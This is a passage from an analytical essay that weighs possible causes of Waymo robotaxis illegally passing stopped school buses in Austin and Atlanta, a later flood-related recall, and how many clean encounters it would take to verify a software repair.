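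Some of the incidents could still be edge cases, and the Atlanta one is the best candidate. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation. The cars probably encounter few school buses from that angle. Wendy Ju, a researcher in human-robot interaction, told The Verge that it is hard to know what to design for without some understanding of everything that might happen.

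Poor visibility could explain why the car first moved off, but it is a weaker explanation for why the car then went around the front of the bus and past the stop arm extended from the bus's left side. Engineers could test this by staging the same approach with the stop arm in different positions and recording when the software detects it.

Waymo ran four hours of tests with the district in early December, using two of its cars and seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions, which suggests it was considering whether its cars had trouble recognising the signals. A district official said two or three more violations followed.

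A session of that length can reveal a frequent failure but can't rule out a rare one. Suppose the two cars each made an approach every two minutes, for a total of 240, without a mistake. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.25%, more than ten times the rate the citations suggest.

### Whether conditions had changed

Two changes in conditions could have contributed. Waymo had recently expanded into new cities, including Atlanta, and the school year had just begun. They predict different patterns:

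- If new cities were the problem, cars would fail more often per encounter in Atlanta and Austin than in Phoenix or San Francisco, even with the same software.
- If the school year was the problem, violations would rise in August because the cars met more buses, but the failure rate per encounter would stay the same.
- If the new software was the problem, the failure rate per encounter would jump in every city as the cars received it, mostly in mid-September.

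School started in Austin one day before Waymo released the software, so comparing the summer with the autumn can't separate their effects. Comparing late August with late September would be more useful, because schools were open in both periods and most cars received the software between them.

Some evidence suggests that violations began before the software was widespread. The district's 19 videos cover the period from the first day of school, 19 August, and Blad reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025. Software released on 20 August could not have caused any violation before that date. The district attached a record of the violations to its letter of 20 November, so an investigator could check the Austin dates quickly.

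Violations may also appear concentrated in Austin because the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A city without cameras could have as many violations and report none, so counts from different districts are not a fair test of whether new cities are harder for the cars.

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing data. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires the company to state how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, where the car had operated, and whether the software treats school buses differently in different places. It also asks for the software version involved in each incident. An investigator could use these answers to calculate failure rates by city, month and version. The start of school is a plausible reason for the increase in violations, but without those rates nobody can say whether it explains all of the increase.

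### A rule against blocking buses

Waymo's explanation involves two parts of its software. The cars had a rule to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. That is sensible when a city bus wants to pull out. Waymo told NHTSA that the failure then happened as follows:

1. A car stopped or slowed for a school bus with active signals.
2. The software, which now used a changed method to predict what other road users would do, concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
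3. It gave getting out of the way priority over staying put.
4. The car drove past the bus.

The rule existed before August, but Waymo says it caused this behaviour only after the company introduced the new prediction method. The fix kept the rule but changed its priority, so a car should no longer move out of the way when it ought to stay stopped for a school bus.

If this account is right, a car should stop or slow before it passes the bus, and its log should show that the software classified the car as being in the way. If engineers replay the encounter, the car should stay put with the software from before August, drive on with the August version and stay put again with the November version. The public record supports the prediction about stopping or slowing in some of the incidents. Waymo says that its engineers found the problem while analysing a rise in the rate of such events, and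 that the repair passed validation, but the recall report contains no replay results.

On this evidence, the rule is a probable cause of the 12 citations Waymo linked to it. The company had the logs and a legal duty to report the defect. But it also had an interest in finding a cause it had already repaired, and the explanation in NHTSA's recall file is Waymo's, not a finding by NHTSA. Independent confirmation would therefore be valuable.

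If Waymo is right, these 12 violations happened because its software gave priority to the wrong instruction, so they should not be called edge cases. More photographs of school buses would not have changed that priority. In the terms of ISO 21448, the fault was an insufficiency of specification, triggered by a mistaken prediction. Improving the prediction could also have prevented the violations, but changing the priority is the better fix because it works even when the prediction is wrong.

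Waymo's broader changes to its driving style may have contributed to the problem. Its cars now go around a stopped delivery truck even if they have to cross a double line, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). This is useful when a truck blocks the lane, but the same maneuver is dangerous around a stopped school bus. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention this change, so an investigator should record it as a hypothesis and check the logs for evidence of it.

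### The remote worker's answer

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin. It sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus.

These facts are preliminary, and the NTSB is still determining the probable cause. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), nevertheless announced a conclusion the NTSB had not reached. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* reports that the worker confirmed no children were present, but the car had sent the worker a different question. The difference affects the remedy because a worker who misjudges a bus's lights needs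 a clearer picture of the bus, while one who overlooks children may need a wider view of the road.

The wrong answer was probably the proximate cause, since the car remained stopped until it received that answer. But this doesn't explain why the car needed to request one. The software may have failed to determine whether the lights were flashing or the arms extended, in which case perception also contributed. Waymo's designers had also allowed a single "No" to override a correct stop.

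Even careful workers will make some mistakes if cars ask for help often enough. If cars asked in 500 encounters a week and workers answered 1% of the questions wrongly, there would be five wrong answers a week. If two workers had to agree before a car could pass a bus, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about once every 20 weeks. But their errors might not be independent, because both would see the same dark or blurred image.

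A CAST analysis would look at which images the worker saw, how much time they had, what Waymo had told them about school buses, and whether anyone checked their answers. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of any remote assistance in the incidents and for the criteria that let a car proceed. Until those records are available, human error should be treated as an explanation for only one incident.

### Driving at school hours

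The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News. The company said it believed its software repairs were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

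This decision determined how many buses the cars would meet while the faulty rule and the worker's mistake went uncorrected, though it caused neither problem. If Waymo had agreed on 20 November, it would probably have prevented most of the violations the district recorded over the next two months. This is an inference from the timing, and neither agency has named the refusal as a contributing factor.

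The case for an earlier restriction is stronger. Waymo's engineers had identified the defect by the end of October, but the company did not finish installing the repair until 17 November. The district recorded five violations between 5 and 14 November. Waymo already knew by then that its cars could drive past a stopped school bus, and it could have kept unrepaired cars away from school routes without waiting for the district to ask.

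Waymo can reply that its passengers would have needed other transport, and that human drivers also pass stopped school buses. The Austin district issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers in about five months. If human drivers pass stopped buses more often than Waymo's cars do, replacing those cars with human drivers for eight hours a day could leave children less safe.

The district responds that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo received two dozen. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the company owns a whole fleet and most others on the list probably own one or two cars. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same roads, and Waymo's argument doesn't include those figures either. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass buses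 before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the rates.

An investigator could use an AcciMap to place these decisions above the software faults and next to regulators' choices. The most useful record would be Waymo's risk assessment from October and November, which should show whether managers considered a restriction and why they rejected it.

### How well the record supports each cause

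The table keeps official findings apart from what an outsider can reasonably infer.

| Explanation | What investigators have found | Inference from the public record | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge case | No finding | Unlikely for school buses in general; possible for the Atlanta approach | Encounters by angle and lighting, including successful ones |
| Distribution shift | No finding | The start of school probably raised the number of violations; the effect of new cities is unknown | Stopped-bus encounters by city, date and software version |
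| Rule against blocking buses | No independent finding; Waymo reported it to NHTSA | Probable for the 12 linked citations, but not a full explanation | Replays on the old, affected and repaired versions |
| Remote worker's error | The NTSB's preliminary facts include one wrong answer | Probable for 12 January; no evidence for the other incidents | Logs of every request for help and its answer |
| Driving at school hours | No finding | Probably increased the number of violations | Waymo's risk assessment and its traffic near buses by hour |

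Several of these causes can apply at once. The August software may have made the cars fail more often just as the school year brought more buses, and the decision to keep driving then exposed more children to the same fault.

### How many clean encounters a repair needs

Waymo could check the repair by counting consecutive school-bus encounters without a violation. Suppose its cars illegally passed one bus in 1,000 before the repair, which is close to the higher of the rates suggested by the citations. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 such encounters would be good evidence that the rate had fallen.

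That only shows that the repair did something. Showing that it removed at least 90% or 99% of the failures takes far longer:

| What the company wants to show with 95% confidence | Clean encounters needed | Time at 2,000 encounters a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 weeks |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 weeks |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 weeks, or about four school years |

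One violation during the check raises the first requirement from 3,000 encounters to about 4,700. Every encounter must involve a bus with active signals, and someone has to confirm, independently of the driving software, that the car behaved correctly.

The Austin cameras offer an independent check that doesn't require knowing the number of encounters. Before the repair, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. If the number of cars and buses stayed the same, two school weeks without a violation would have been good evidence of some improvement, since the chance of seeing none in two weeks at the old rate is about 5%. Showing a 90% reduction would take 20 school weeks without a violation.

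The November repair failed even the shorter test. The district reported five more violations in the roughly eight weeks to mid-January. At the old rate, eight weeks would bring 12 violations on average, and five or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time, so the repair seems to have helped. But buses don't run during school holidays. If three of the eight weeks were holidays, the average would be only 7.5, and five or fewer would occur about 24% of the time, so the count would be compatible with a repair that made no difference.

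It is also consistent with the repair having completely fixed the fault it targeted. The violation on 12 January followed a remote worker's answer, and The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a car on 19 December that slowed without fully stopping. The repair may not have been designed to prevent either. To judge the repair itself, engineers would have to count how often the new software drove past a bus to get out of its way, but they would have to count every violation to judge whether the cars were safe around buses.

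NHTSA's query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents" came after the repair date, in the wording quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

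That majority shows that violations continued, but it doesn't show that the cars failed as often as before. If there were 20 incidents in the ten school weeks before the repair and 25 in the 20 school weeks after it, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate fell by more than a third. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) says the actual totals are confidential. They may be larger than the news reports suggest. If NHTSA counted all 19 early Austin violations, it must know of at least 20 later ones, far more than the district had announced by mid-January.

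Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This can be true even if most incidents came after the November repair, because they could have happened between November and March. If the claim is accurate, the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November are enough to show a 90% reduction in Austin, provided that Waymo's cars were still driving near buses at school hours and the district was still checking its cameras and issuing citations. Even then, the reduction might have come from later software or better remote assistance instead of the November repair.

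### The recall over flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed and carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, covers 3,791 vehicles and warns that a car could lose control in such water.

Here an edge case or a distribution shift is more plausible. Deep floods on fast roads are rare in most places, and Waymo was expanding into new regions. The recall report doesn't name the city, but Head Topics places the event in San Antonio, one of three Texas cities Waymo had recently announced plans to enter. If San Antonio floods more often than the cities where Waymo had already driven, moving there would have exposed a rare weakness more often. To check this, Waymo would need to compare how many flooded roads its cars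 met per million miles in each city. If the rates were similar, the flood would be an edge case without a shift.

The two recalls also cover different ranges of software. The school-bus recall covers versions from 20 August to early November 2025, which suggests that a specific change caused the problem. The flood recall covers software dating back to March 2022 and doesn't identify any release as the cause. That is consistent with new conditions exposing an old weakness, although the report describes only one event.

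Neither label explains the whole failure. The car had detected the water, so a lack of training images of floods probably isn't the main problem. It slowed down when it should have stopped, which suggests that engineers had set the wrong rule for uncertain depth or never set one. The report doesn't give a cause, so this too is an inference.

Waymo restricted its cars on the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood while it worked on a permanent repair. It had refused to take this kind of measure during school hours in Austin. Avoiding a few roads during storms disrupts service much less than stopping it for eight hours every school day, but the flood recall shows that Waymo could limit where and when its cars drove before it had a permanent repair.

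Counting the floods that the cars handle without a failure will be of little use for checking the permanent repair. If the fleet met ten such floods a year, it would take almost three years to reach the 29 encounters without a failure needed to show even that the cars fail to stop less than 10% of the time. With the restrictions in place, the fleet should meet even fewer floods. Waymo will need a test track that it can flood to different depths, and simulations that it has checked against results from the track.
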